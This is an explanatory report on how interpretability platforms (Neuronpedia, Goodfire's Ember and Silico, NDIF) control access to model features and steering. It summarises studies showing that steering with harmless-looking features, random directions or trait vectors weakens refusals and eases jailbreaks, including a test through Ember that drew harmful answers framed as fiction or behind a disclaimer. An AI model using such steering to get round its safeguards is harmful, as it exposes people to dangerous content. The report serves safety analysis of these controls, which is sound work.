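| Search by meaning | A phrase, for comparison with the labels | The label |
| Search by inference | Any text, which the site runs through the model to find the most active features | The feature itself, or the option to enter such text |
| Feature number, shared link or random jump | A number, a link or nothing | The feature's page |
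| Programming interface or bulk export | A program, or a request for a file | The entry in the stored data, before anyone copies it |

Search by inference matters most here because it doesn't depend on labels. A researcher who enters a threatening message will find features for threats even if those features are mislabeled or unlabeled. To keep harmful features out of reach, an operator would have to remove them, as Goodfire did, or screen what visitors type.

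### Neuronpedia's terms and the absence of a filter

Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), last updated on 13 January 2025, sets two main rules for visitors' behaviour. The first is not to do anything illegal under the visitor's own law or California's. Lin's team gives spamming the site and abusing the voting system as examples, and adds, "We're not sure how you could use Neuronpedia to do anything illegal". The second is not to be mean. Neuronpedia bans people who abuse or harm other users and reserves the right to define harmful behaviour.

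Both rules make sense for a site where people vote on explanations and write their own, but neither covers material that comes from a model or a dataset. A user could lose their account for insulting another user with a slur, but the terms do not restrict a feature page whose activating examples are slurs.

Neuronpedia documents no filter on features, labels, activating examples or the text that visitors enter, whether in its terms, its *API and Exports*, or Lin's account of the open-source release. The software could still contain an undocumented filter. The site saves search and steering results so that it can reload them quickly, and other visitors can see them only if the user shares the link. Neuronpedia describes this as a way to save time and computing power, and does not suggest that anyone reviews the results.

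Features with alarming labels are publicly visible. A feature of GPT-2 small has the label "words related to violent actions or events", and a second label, from a newer model, refers to serious injuries and deaths. Neuronpedia shows entry 4,131 of Google DeepMind's dictionary for Gemma 3 27B under the label "harmful, unethical, illegal content". The words it promotes most strongly are "harmful", "unethical" and "illegal", with scores of 1.44, 1.20 and 1.13, and the Chinese word for "harmful" is also near the top. These scores are about ten times as high as those for Goodfire's "provide harmful output" feature, though scores from different models aren't strictly comparable.

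The page for entry 4,131 has a second label, which a visitor requested from GPT-5 mini. It describes text about safety restrictions, content policies and refusals to produce harmful material. If that is right, the feature has more to do with the model's caution than with harmful content, and a moderator who trusted the first label would have deleted something that helps explain refusals. The words the feature promotes fit either label, since a refusal is also likely to contain "harmful" and "unethical".

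The page listed no activating examples, and a display fault explains this better than a redaction rule that Neuronpedia has never announced. Neuronpedia reports that the feature is active on 0.166% of tokens in a sample of 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Judging by its name, the method behind the second label uses pairs of tokens and activation values, so the site's labelling tool probably had examples to work from.

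The prompts for that page came from two collections of conversations, listed as "lmsys" and "oasst1". The first is presumably LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Goodfire used for its dictionaries. Goodfire moderated its sample texts before giving the public access, while Neuronpedia, which serves people who study models, displays the chats.

Neuronpedia does pass on restrictions that others have imposed. Its copy of Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B is the moderated version, so visitors cannot search for the removed features there either.

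### Exports and open code

Anyone can copy all of Neuronpedia's data through its public API, and some dictionaries are available as complete downloads. People can request other downloads by email and usually get them within 48 hours. Goodfire makes a similar offer to safety researchers, but Neuronpedia introduced its downloads for convenience and to keep heavy users from overloading its server. It sets no conditions on who may ask or why.

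On 31 March 2025 Lin also released the site's code and more than four terabytes of data. The data included everything public on Neuronpedia at the time: 11 models, over 60 million features and similar entries, over 50 million explanations and more than three billion activations. Users can run their own copy of the site, publicly or privately, with their own models and dictionaries. Decode describes the code and data as MIT-licensed.

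This limits what Neuronpedia could achieve by starting to filter now. It could remove a feature from its own site, but not from the copies that others have made since 2025. Anyone who runs a private copy can also load a dictionary that Neuronpedia would refuse to host. Whoever trains the dictionary therefore has the most power to withhold a feature, before the first upload.

### Licences and the conference checklist

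A licence on a feature set could forbid harmful uses even if the explorer doesn't, and developers of open models sometimes attach such conditions to the weights. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders have a Creative Commons licence. Licences of that type cover matters such as credit, commercial use and adaptation, but don't list forbidden harmful uses.

Whether a model's use restrictions carry over to a dictionary depends partly on who made the dictionary. Google made both Gemma 3 and Gemma Scope 2, so it could set the terms for each, as Alibaba could for Qwen and Qwen Scope. Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, comes from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which cannot relax Meta's conditions. If Meta's licence defines derived works to include a network trained on Llama's activations, those conditions apply whatever licence the team attaches.

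The legal question makes little practical difference to people steering a model on their own computers, because they need the model's weights, which come with the model's terms. It matters more for reading labels and examples, which doesn't involve running the model, and for use through a website. Neuronpedia's visitors never download a model, and its *Introduction* advertises free tools that need no setup and no GPU, the specialised chip normally required to run a large model. A developer may require a host to pass on its restrictions, but Neuronpedia's terms of use contain no such clause beyond a general ban on illegal conduct.

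Research conferences add another rule for authors. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, asks for a checklist with each paper. One question is whether the authors describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and authors who see no such risk can answer "not applicable". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gave that answer for its new dictionaries, but one paper can't show how common the answer is.

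Answering "not applicable" seems reasonable for dictionaries of small and medium-sized models, but the authors estimate the risk themselves and need not have looked for harmful features. Gao and colleagues needed only a quick search to find features for child sexual content in a dictionary for a tiny model. Asking authors to run such a search before they answer "not applicable" would add little work, although finding such a feature would not by itself show a high risk of misuse. The checklist also applies only to people who submit papers. Neuronpedia hosts several dictionaries by individual researchers, who can upload their work without sending it to a conference.

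### Why researchers want harmful features on display

The strongest reason to leave explorers unmoderated is that some researchers study harmful features. In autumn 2025 Neuronpedia added a set of "misaligned persona" features, which concern a model taking on a character with bad intentions. Arditi and Chen had reproduced earlier work on such features in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The release covers seven layers of each model and includes labels and two sets of activating examples, one from chats and one from other text. Anyone can export the data. Neuronpedia also enabled steering for the Llama version.

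Goodfire's filter for malicious behaviours would remove the features that the misaligned persona release is about. Both developers worked on the same Llama model, and both sets include layer 19, so researchers can choose between Goodfire's moderated dictionary for that layer and one from a set whose announcement mentions no removals.

OpenAI's research on models that have gone wrong shows how a missing feature could mislead researchers. In one project, OpenAI researchers compared a model before and after a problematic round of further training and picked out the SAE features whose activity had changed most. They then steered the model with each of those features and had a language model grade many of the resulting answers to see which features caused the unexpected behaviour. Steering with every feature would have taken too much computation, so they could only find causes among the features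 they had picked. If a developer had removed the responsible feature, others would have taken its place in the selection, as in the *AuditBench* tool, and the researchers might have blamed one of those. The method can miss the cause even with a complete dictionary, because the features that change most are not always the ones that matter.

A cautious moderator would first remove features for bad content, but these features can also help reduce it. When Gao and colleagues set GPT-2's profanity feature to negative values, the model swore significantly less, though it still sometimes copied profanity from the prompt. Lin's team also needed such features for a prototype dashboard that tests a model's safety. They built it with only small changes to Neuronpedia's steering page, and Lin wrote that they could easily have extended it to topics such as deception and violence.

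Explorers can still avoid showing offensive passages to people who did not ask for them. Neuronpedia has a button that jumps to a random feature, and someone who presses it has not agreed to read about violent crime. The site could cover the examples for flagged features until the visitor clicks to reveal them, and leave search, testing and exports as they are. If a feature were flagged by mistake, a researcher would then need only one extra click to see its examples, whereas researchers lose any feature that is wrongly left out of Goodfire's files.

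## What can a developer control by offering steering only through an API?

Visitors to Neuronpedia can steer models as well as read about their features. The steering happens on the site's servers, which receive a request and send back text. An application programming interface, or API, is a connection that lets one program send requests like these to another. A developer who offers steering only through an API keeps the model, the dictionary and the steering software, so every request must pass through machines the developer controls.

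### The path of a steering request

A request needs a prompt, a feature and a strength. In the pirate example, these would be a question about the Andromeda Galaxy, the number of the talk-like-a-pirate feature, and how far to turn it up. The server runs the model on the prompt, changes the activations and returns the answer. Neuronpedia's *Steering* documents a format in which the user also names the model and can set the answer's maximum length and randomness, and the server returns an unsteered answer next to the steered one.

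Before any request arrives, the operator can decide who gets an account. It can accept anyone with an email address, review applicants or require a contract. Accounts let the operator connect a request to a person and block that person, but they don't make steering safer by themselves.

The operator also decides what users can steer with. If a request may contain only feature numbers, users choose from the operator's list, and a number the operator has removed does nothing. If users may upload their own vectors, the operator has no list to filter, because a vector can point in any direction.

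A developer who wants to limit how much steering changes the activation has to cap the sum of the changes, because limits on individual features don't cap the total. In its 2024 research preview, Goodfire kept each feature's value between −h_max and h_max, where h_max was the highest value it had seen for that feature in the texts it used for labelling. (A negative setting blocks the feature.) Steering feature i changes the activation by (h̃_i − h_i) d_i, where h_i is the feature's original value, h̃_i is its new value and d_i is its decoder vector. An inactive feature could therefore move the activation by at most h_max times the length of its decoder vector. But if two inactive features each have a limit of 3 and both have the decoder vector (1, 0), as echo features might, turning both up to their limits adds (6, 0) to the activation, twice what either could add alone.

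The same number can also mean different things. Neuronpedia offers three steering methods, and their effects are easy to compare on an activation of (3, 2) with the vector (0, 1) and a strength of 1:

| Method | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple additive (the default) | Adds the strength times the vector | (3, 3) |
| Orthogonal decomposition | Multiplies the part of the activation along the vector by the strength | (3, 2) |
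| Projection cap | Stops the activation from going past the strength along the vector | (3, 1) |

A strength of 1 can raise, lower or not change the second number depending on the method, so an operator would need a separate cap for each method.

The operator can use a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to check the prompt before the steered model runs and the answer afterwards. If the classifier is a separate model, the user's steering doesn't affect it. The operator can also limit how many requests a user sends in an hour, which keeps the servers available and slows down anyone who tries one feature after another in search of a harmful effect. It can log requests and answers to look for misuse later, and it can close the service.

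### Ember, Neuronpedia and Golden Gate Claude

On 23 December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, the service it had filtered its dictionaries for. Ember served Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Goodfire described it as the first hosted API for this kind of interpretability work. Early users included Rakuten, as well as Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which both test AI models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. The launch post invited readers to start using the API immediately.

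Goodfire removed some features from Ember and wrote that it also monitored and filtered user inputs and model outputs to prevent misuse. It did not describe the classifier or say what happened to users whose requests were blocked. Its invitation to safety researchers covered the removed features. It did not offer to turn off the monitoring and filtering, although someone studying how a feature produces harmful answers would need to see those answers.

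Goodfire knew that steering could weaken a model's safeguards. Before the preview, it had worked with Haize Labs on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and it looked forward to steering that could "elicit jailbreaks", or get models past their refusals. For Ember's launch, it demonstrated how steering could strengthen safeguards instead. Its software detected the pattern of a jailbreak in the activations and then turned up the model's refusal feature. Goodfire tested this with prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection of forbidden requests, and claimed that it drastically improved robustness without reducing performance. An operator could run such a safeguard on every request, whatever features the user had chosen, but Goodfire presented it as something customers could build.

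Neuronpedia's service has far fewer restrictions. Users can steer with any feature on the site if the site runs its model. They need to sign in only to add their own vectors, and a program that adds them needs an account key, according to the page for Neuronpedia's Python package. The documentation's sample steering request, sent directly to the server, includes no key. Users set each feature's strength with a slider, and another setting multiplies all the strengths. The only documented limit on use is 240 steering requests an hour. Neuronpedia describes no cap on strength and no check on prompts or answers.

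Its documentation compares the service with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that Anthropic briefly opened to the public in 2024. Anthropic fixed the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value in one of its own models and let people chat with the result, which brought up the bridge at almost every opportunity. Users could only write prompts, so there was no list of features to filter or steering strength to cap. Because the weights were closed, nobody outside the company could run the steered model after Anthropic ended the demonstration.

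| | Ember | Neuronpedia | Golden Gate Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the steered model | Open | Open | Closed |
| Features a user could choose | Goodfire's dictionaries, without the removed features | Any feature on a model the site runs, or an uploaded vector | None: Anthropic fixed one |
| Who set the strength | The user | The user, with no documented cap | Anthropic |
| Checks on prompts and answers | Both, by Goodfire's account | None documented | Not needed for the choice of feature; others not known |
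| Documented limit on requests | Not known | 240 an hour | Not known |
| Status in October 2026 | Closed to the public in February 2026 | Running | Ended in 2024 |

Neuronpedia can be open partly because its models are open. A user who ran into a restriction on the site could download the same model and steer it without going through an operator.

### Harmless features that weaken refusals

Research since 2025 has shown that steering with even harmless features can make a model answer requests that it would normally refuse. An operator therefore can't rely on a blocklist that removes the features for violence and fraud but lets customers steer freely with the rest.

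Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, all of which their models refused without steering. They pushed the models' activations in random directions, which stood for no concept, and had another language model judge whether each answer was harmful, counting nonsense as safe. In the latest version of the paper, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. The first version reported a range of 2–27%.

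The researchers also steered with 1,000 features from the moderated dictionary that Goodfire released for Llama 3.1 8B, which makes the study a fairly direct test of Goodfire's filter. On a single harmful request, these features produced harmful answers 1–4 percentage points more often than random directions did. Over all 100 requests, features and random directions both produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time on this model, though the researchers applied the two kinds of steering at different layers. The features that weakened refusals most had labels from Goodfire's own API that described ordinary, harmless concepts, so a moderator reading the labels would have had no reason to delete those features.

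Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The results section gives 4.6% for Goodfire's features, but the conclusion gives 11%. The most effective feature worked on 49 of the 100 requests according to the text, but on 35 according to a figure caption. The text also counts 668 features that worked on at least five requests each, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 4.6 per feature unless almost all of the 668 worked on only slightly more than five. Some of these numbers may be left over from the earlier version. The main result doesn't depend on them, because every version reports that harmless features raise the rate from zero, and by about as much as random directions do.

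The rates also vary widely by type of request. When steered with random directions, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to about 13% of requests involving fraud or deception, but to only about 0.1% of those for sexual content. No feature elicited harmful answers to every request, and a feature that did so for one request was barely more likely than any other to do so for another. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from this that screening features in advance is practically infeasible.

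That conclusion is a little too strong for a single round of tests. Goodfire left about 45,900 entries in the 8B dictionary, so testing each one on 100 requests would mean generating about 4.6 million answers, which a company could afford for a small model. But a feature that passed on those 100 requests might fail on another, and customers can steer with several features at once, which gives more than a billion pairs alone. The test would also flag many features. If 668 in 1,000 worked on at least five requests, deleting every such feature would remove most of the dictionary.

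Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited a different source of steering vectors in six open models from three families. They built each vector from pairs of answers that did and did not show some trait, and chose traits with no explicit connection to refusing. In the most extreme case, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 4% of the test requests without steering and to 42% when steered towards one such trait. Steering typically changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points when the prompt contained no attack wording. Combined with simple, well-known attack wordings, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points in some cases and lowered it by as much as 50 in others.

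Some of the steering vectors made the models safer, and Li and colleagues think this is because those vectors pointed along a direction in the activations that earlier research had associated with refusing. In five of the six models, the more a vector pointed along that direction, the more it reduced harmful answers. In those five, this relationship explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in tests with one kind of attack wording, but in the smallest model it explained almost none.

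An operator could use this to screen vectors without running thousands of tests. It could also repair them by subtracting the part that overlaps with the refusal direction. If v is the vector a user wants to steer with and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the repaired vector is

v′ = v − (v · r) r

Suppose the steering vector is v = (3, −1) and the refusal direction is r = (0, 1). Then v · r is −1, and removing the part of v that lies along r gives (3, 0), which no longer pushes against refusing. Li and colleagues tried this repair and found that it typically reduced the effect on safety by only 15–25%. They suggest that refusing involves more than one direction, or that later layers of the model restore what the repair removes.

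The screen would probably work even worse on a service like Ember. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their harmful SAE features and a refusal direction, so those features would have passed the screen. Li and colleagues didn't test SAE features. They expect their findings to carry over to other kinds of steering, but here the evidence from Goodfire's dictionary suggests otherwise.

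Steering can still weaken a model's safeguards when users can't choose the feature. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied models in which the developer applies one fixed vector to every conversation and users can neither see nor change it, as with Golden Gate Claude. They built one vector to make models less likely to refuse harmless requests and another to make them answer in JSON, a data format that programs can read. Both vectors worked as intended, and the share of valid JSON answers rose from 61% to 74% in one model and from 69% to 81% in another. But the steered models also became easier to jailbreak with automated attacks that only send prompts and read answers, with success rates above 80% on a standard set of harmful requests.

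The vector against unnecessary refusals is the less surprising of the two, because Xiong and colleagues made it by comparing refusals with compliant answers and then pushing the model away from refusing. The formatting vector has nothing to do with safety, but they found that both vectors make an answer less likely to open with the words of a refusal, and a model that has started to comply tends to continue. Nobody appears to have published such a test for Golden Gate Claude. However, an operator can test a fixed feature far more thoroughly than a menu of thousands, because there is only one steered model to attack.

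### Which controls still work

The evidence is worst for the feature list. On average, 1,000 of the features that Goodfire's filter left in place weakened refusals as much as random directions did. Li and colleagues' results also count against letting users upload vectors, unless another control catches the harmful answers.

A cap on steering strength helps only if it is low. At the strength Korznikov and colleagues used for their main test of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. An operator who set the cap by checking whether the model still gives sensible answers would have allowed that strength. On one request, steering with SAE features at that strength produced harmful answers 1% of the time, and weaker steering still did so 0.2% of the time. An even lower cap would probably stop many features from doing what customers want.

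Rate limits slow experiments without preventing them. Korznikov and colleagues' test of 1,000 features on 100 requests needed 100,000 answers, which would take more than 17 days at Neuronpedia's limit of 240 requests an hour. Someone who wants only one harmful answer needs far fewer. If 4.6% of steered answers were harmful, a user sending requests at that limit would get about 11 harmful answers an hour.

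Checks on text do better because they don't depend on why the model misbehaved. A classifier that reads the prompt can reject the requests in JailbreakBench before any steering happens, because they are openly harmful. Attackers can disguise a prompt, as the automated attacks in Xiong and colleagues' tests do, but the answer still has to contain the harmful material, so a classifier can look for it there. If an output check caught nine in ten harmful answers, the 11 an hour in the example above would fall to about one.

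Korznikov and colleagues in effect built such a check for their own experiment. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the judge, and when people reviewed its verdicts, 94% of the answers it had called harmful were harmful. That figure does not measure how many harmful answers the judge misses, which matters more to an operator. Still, a model that small could evidently tell harmful answers from refusals well enough for research, and an operator would only have to pay to run it on each answer.

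Ember's own checks did not stop Korznikov and colleagues. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with one of the harmless-looking features through Goodfire's public API, using the default settings, and the model gave harmful answers to two openly harmful requests. One answer opened with a disclaimer and then complied, and the other presented the material as fiction. The researchers don't discuss Ember's filters when describing the test, so it isn't clear whether the filters missed these exchanges or did not cover them. They also report only examples, with no count of how often the API blocked something, so the test is good evidence that Ember's checks had gaps but weak evidence of how large those gaps were.

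Accounts and logs would not have stopped either answer, but Goodfire could have used them to find the answers later, then warned the user or closed the account. This helps more with deliberate misuse than with accidents, which are largely what the steering studies are about. A company that used Ember to give a chatbot a friendlier style could have weakened the chatbot's refusals without noticing, and the harmful requests would then have come from the company's customers. Goodfire could have protected those customers by checking the answers or by warning the company that its settings had changed how the model refuses.

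### Ember's closure and the move to Silico

Goodfire announced in February 2026, in a note added to its 2024 preview post, that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. It gave no reason in the note and has not publicly linked the closure to misuse or to the research on refusals. It had already updated its launch post in April 2025 to describe Ember as a general-purpose platform for many kinds of AI model, with steering Llama as an early application.

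Organisations could still hire Goodfire's researchers directly. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, which introduces an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, mentions that these engagements can easily cost seven figures. At the end of April 2026, the company released Silico, which MIT Technology Review's *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026) described as a tool that lets researchers and engineers look inside a model and adjust its parameters during training.

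Goodfire now sells Silico in place of Ember, but it is a different kind of product. Silico began as an internal tool and includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Customers use it with their own models and data, whereas Ember gave everyone the same two Llama models and a menu of features.

Goodfire now relies mainly on controlling who its customers are. Visitors can request access to its product Silico on the page *Build AI models the way you write software*. The Cognitive Revolution reported that enterprise customers pay $1,000 per user per month and that special pricing and grants for safety researchers would follow soon. The analyst firm Verdantix describes a downloadable version for individual researchers with Apple computers and an enterprise version that a team can run on its own infrastructure.

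Under Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use*, a customer signs an order form, may use the platform only for its internal business purposes, and is responsible for everything its authorised users do. Goodfire collects usage data and records of the work, including prompts, outputs and the steps an agent takes. It can suspend anyone whose use breaks the agreement or creates a security or legal risk, and it can end a pilot at any time. The restrictions on use forbid anything illegal but, unlike Ember's, don't list harmful topics or features. This difference is sensible because a company studying its own model already has the weights, so hiding features from it would achieve little. Goodfire also gets a permanent licence to train and improve its platform using records of customers' work, as long as it doesn't identify the customer. This licence might put off a researcher with sensitive results.

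### Published work that depended on Ember

When a developer closes an API, nobody can repeat the experiments that people ran through it. This affects only part of *The Rogue Scalpel*. Its main tests used an SAE that Goodfire had published for download, so anyone can still repeat them. The test through Ember, Goodfire's API, used default settings that the company had not published, so nobody can now check how the service would respond to the two requests in that test or whether its filters would have caught others. The feature labels also came from the API. The numbers of the most effective features still identify the same decoder vectors, but anyone who wants to confirm that the labels were harmless needs a saved copy of them or has to write new ones.

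Auto Steer, which chose features from a plain-language request, existed only as part of Goodfire's service. Another team could build something similar from the published SAE, but could not tell whether different results came from the method or from settings only Goodfire knew. Viewers also cannot repeat a live demonstration from a 2025 conference, in which a Goodfire employee used Ember to find and change the feature behind a confidentiality failure in a Llama model. AI Engineer, which published the talk, now describes the interfaces in it as historical.

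The SAEs that Goodfire released for download in January 2025 have remained much more useful, because they work without Ember. A researcher who downloaded them has the encoder, the decoder vectors and a steering method that Goodfire published in full, and the company cannot take these away.

Neuronpedia still listed the 70B dictionary in 2026, and the site lets users steer with any feature whose model it runs. As long as it runs Llama 3.3 70B, people without the hardware to run the model themselves can again steer it with Goodfire's features through an API. They get the same moderated feature list that Ember offered, but without Goodfire's checks on prompts and answers.

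## How does the National Deep Inference Fabric work, and what does it restrict?

Ember let customers choose features and set their strengths, and Neuronpedia still does. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) instead lets users write their own experiments, which it runs on a server that already holds the model. Someone with an ordinary laptop can therefore read or change any layer of a model that fills several large GPUs. A team at Northeastern University in Boston built NDIF to share expensive hardware. The models it hosts have public weights, so the team had nothing about them to keep secret. NDIF's limits mostly concern who gets an account, how much the machines can handle, and what one user's experiment can do to the server and to other users.

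*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's two parts. NNsight is a free Python library that extends PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build and run neural networks. It works on any computer, with any PyTorch model that fits on that computer. NDIF is a service that receives experiments written with NNsight and runs them on models too large for the user's computer.

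### Why open weights were not enough

Researchers need enough GPU memory to load a model before they can study it on their own hardware. At two bytes per number, the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B require 810 gigabytes of GPU memory while the model runs. NDIF's director made this argument when the project began, and put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters, even for models anyone may download (Bau 2024, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*).

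Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked for signs of this limit in published research. They recorded the largest model studied in each of 184 papers on the internals of open models, taken from the references of one survey of the field. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

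Hardware probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because small models are quicker to experiment on and a researcher testing a new method may not need a large one. But the survey suggests that releasing weights had not, by itself, led most interpretability researchers to study models anywhere near as strong as the best open ones.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants the activations of Llama 3.1 70B at layer 50, at the last token of a question about the Andromeda Galaxy. With NNsight the whole experiment is four lines:

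```
from nnsight import LanguageModel
lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-70B")
with lm.trace("How far away is the Andromeda Galaxy?", remote=True):
    x = lm.model.layers[50].output[0][:, -1].save()
```

At the second line, NNsight fetches a small configuration file from Hugging Face instead of downloading the model. It then builds an empty copy of the model, with the names and shapes of all the layers but none of the weights, so the researcher can refer to layer 50 as if the model were on the laptop.

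NNsight records each operation inside the indented block but runs none of them until the block ends. By then it has built an intervention graph, a description of the experiment that a program can store, send or run.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define the graph in two pieces. The model's own computation is a graph C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values the model produces, A is the set of operations it performs, and E is the set of arrows between them. Each arrow leads from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to the value it produces. The experiment is a second, much smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two further sets of arrows connect them:

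G ⊆ V × A′

S ⊆ V′ × A

The arrows in G, called getters, carry values from the model into the experiment, and the arrows in S, called setters, carry values back. The code above needs one getter, from the output of layer 50 to the operation that picks out the last token, and no setter. For steering, a getter would bring in the activation x, the experiment would compute x + αv, and a setter would pass the result to the next layer in place of x.

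The combined graph can't contain a loop. An experiment can use the output of layer 50 to change layer 60, but it can't use the output of layer 60 to change layer 50 in the same run, because layer 50 runs first. Doing that requires running the model twice, and NNsight can bundle several runs into one request so that later runs can use values from earlier ones.

Because the code contains `remote=True`, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as JSON. Otherwise, it would load the weights and run everything on the researcher's own machine. The request joins a queue for its model. NDIF splits the weights of the largest models across many GPUs, each of which receives the full graph but holds only a slice of the model. When the experiment uses an activation that is split across several GPUs, the server assembles it, carries out the researcher's operations, and splits it again.

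Researchers get back only the values they mark with `.save()`. The server discards every other intermediate value once no later step uses it. When the run ends, the server puts the saved results in storage and notifies the researcher's program, which fetches them.

In this example the researcher receives 8,192 numbers, about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. The weights, about 141 gigabytes, and the activations of the other 79 layers stay on the server.

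Changing activations takes no more code than reading them. In one example from the paper, the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B with "The truth is the" and set three neurons in layer 16 to a value of 10. The model then continued with "lie" instead of "truth". Users can also train a linear probe (a simple network that predicts something from activations) on the server, or a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour. In the second case, the researcher downloads only the extra weights.

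Remote access saves less downloading as the researcher requests more activations. At 16 kilobytes per token, one layer's activations take up more space than the whole 70B model after about 8.6 million tokens. Training a sparse autoencoder on the activations usually takes more tokens than that, so it makes sense to train it on the server or download the model.

### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the speed of NDIF with that of a private machine, a single cluster node with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. They timed activation patching, a standard technique that copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. They ran 128 trials per setting, each on one batch of 32 sentences from a dataset in which the model has to work out who receives something. The times are averages in seconds.

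| Model | Loading, private node | Loading, NDIF | One batch, private node | One batch, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF avoids nearly all of the loading time because the models are already in memory. But each batch typically takes a third to two-thirds of a second longer, because the request and the results travel over a network.

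The paper claims that remote execution gives faster runtimes for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. Its own figures support this only if loading counts as part of the runtime. Leaving loading out, the private node was faster at every size. Researchers normally load a model once and then run many batches, so what matters is how many. For Llama 3.1 70B, n batches take

43.617 + 1.992n seconds on the private node

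0.695 + 2.369n seconds on NDIF

and the two are equal at n ≈ 114, or roughly 3,600 sentences. For a larger experiment, someone who has the private node would save time by using it. Most of NDIF's intended users don't have one, so for them the speed comparison matters less than the fact that the experiment runs at all.

Petals is an older system in which volunteers each hold a few layers of a model and pass activations along. It was about as fast as NDIF at ordinary text prediction. NDIF was much faster at activation patching, because a Petals user has to download the activation, change it locally and send it back, whereas NDIF changes it where the model runs.

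The researchers also simulated 1 to 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B at once on a single GPU. Each simulated user sent a prompt of up to 24 tokens and asked for the output of a random layer. Users share one copy of the weights in memory, but the server runs their requests one after another, so the median waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. The team planned to combine several users' requests into one run but had not yet built this when it published the paper.

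These requests were short, and a researcher training a probe over many batches would hold up the queue for longer. The system's developers ran the speed tests, but the experiment code is public, so anyone can rerun them.

### Machines, models and keys

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. According to a June 2026 copy of its home page, NDIF's share of Delta is one node with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40 GPUs each, 32 GPUs in total.

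The same page lists four models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B are "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, are "warm". NDIF doesn't explain the terms there, but presumably a hot model is in memory and a warm one needs some time to load. This is plausible because eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, have about 1.1 terabytes in total, which is too little to hold both warm models at once. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, and DeepSeek R1 needs another 671 even at one byte per parameter.

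Users can also work with models outside that list. On a slightly earlier version of its home page, NDIF shows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell, and offers to deploy other models on demand, including checkpoints, which are snapshots from partway through a model's training.

NDIF's descriptions of who may use its service don't quite agree. NDIF's *Get Started* says that an API key is free and all the models are open for public use. NDIF's *The Fabric* offers the publicly funded computing to educational and research users "with a U.S. affiliation or collaborator", so a researcher abroad could qualify through an American colleague. These users create an account through CILogin, a service for signing in with a university identity. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the documentation for a tool that trains probes through NDIF, says that only users based in the United States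 have access.

People once seem to have needed to apply separately to use the largest models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank the early testers of a pilot programme for Llama 3.1 405B, and Granted AI's *NSF National Deep Inference Fabric*, a grants website listing that reproduces older NDIF text, invites applications to a pilot for "expanded remote model access". The June 2026 home page mentions no such application and describes all its models, including the two largest, as free for research use.

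People who don't write code can use Workbench, NDIF's web application, which runs experiments on the hosted models from a browser.

### eDIF, the European version

Researchers at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany set up a European counterpart to NDIF with the NDIF team's help. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot that ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The researchers installed NDIF's public server code on one machine with eight Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs, and users connected to it through NNsight.

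The machine held GPT-2 small and two distilled versions of DeepSeek R1, which are smaller Llama models trained to imitate it. GPT-2 used one GPU, the 8B model two and the 70B model five, which filled all eight. Models couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had a 48-gigabyte GPU to itself.

The team accepted 16 of the 29 researchers who applied, and those accepted came from seven countries. Applicants needed a European affiliation, a focus on interpretability, and an experiment the machine could run. This is gating, but the published criteria deal with expertise and computing needs, not misuse.

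Traffic grew from a few requests in mid-May to more than 700 on one day in late June. The server mostly handled the load, though models sometimes froze, and some experiments crashed when a model was spread over several GPUs. Users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations because of the large amounts of data being saved. They asked for a way to train dictionaries on the server, which would have removed much of the need for those downloads.

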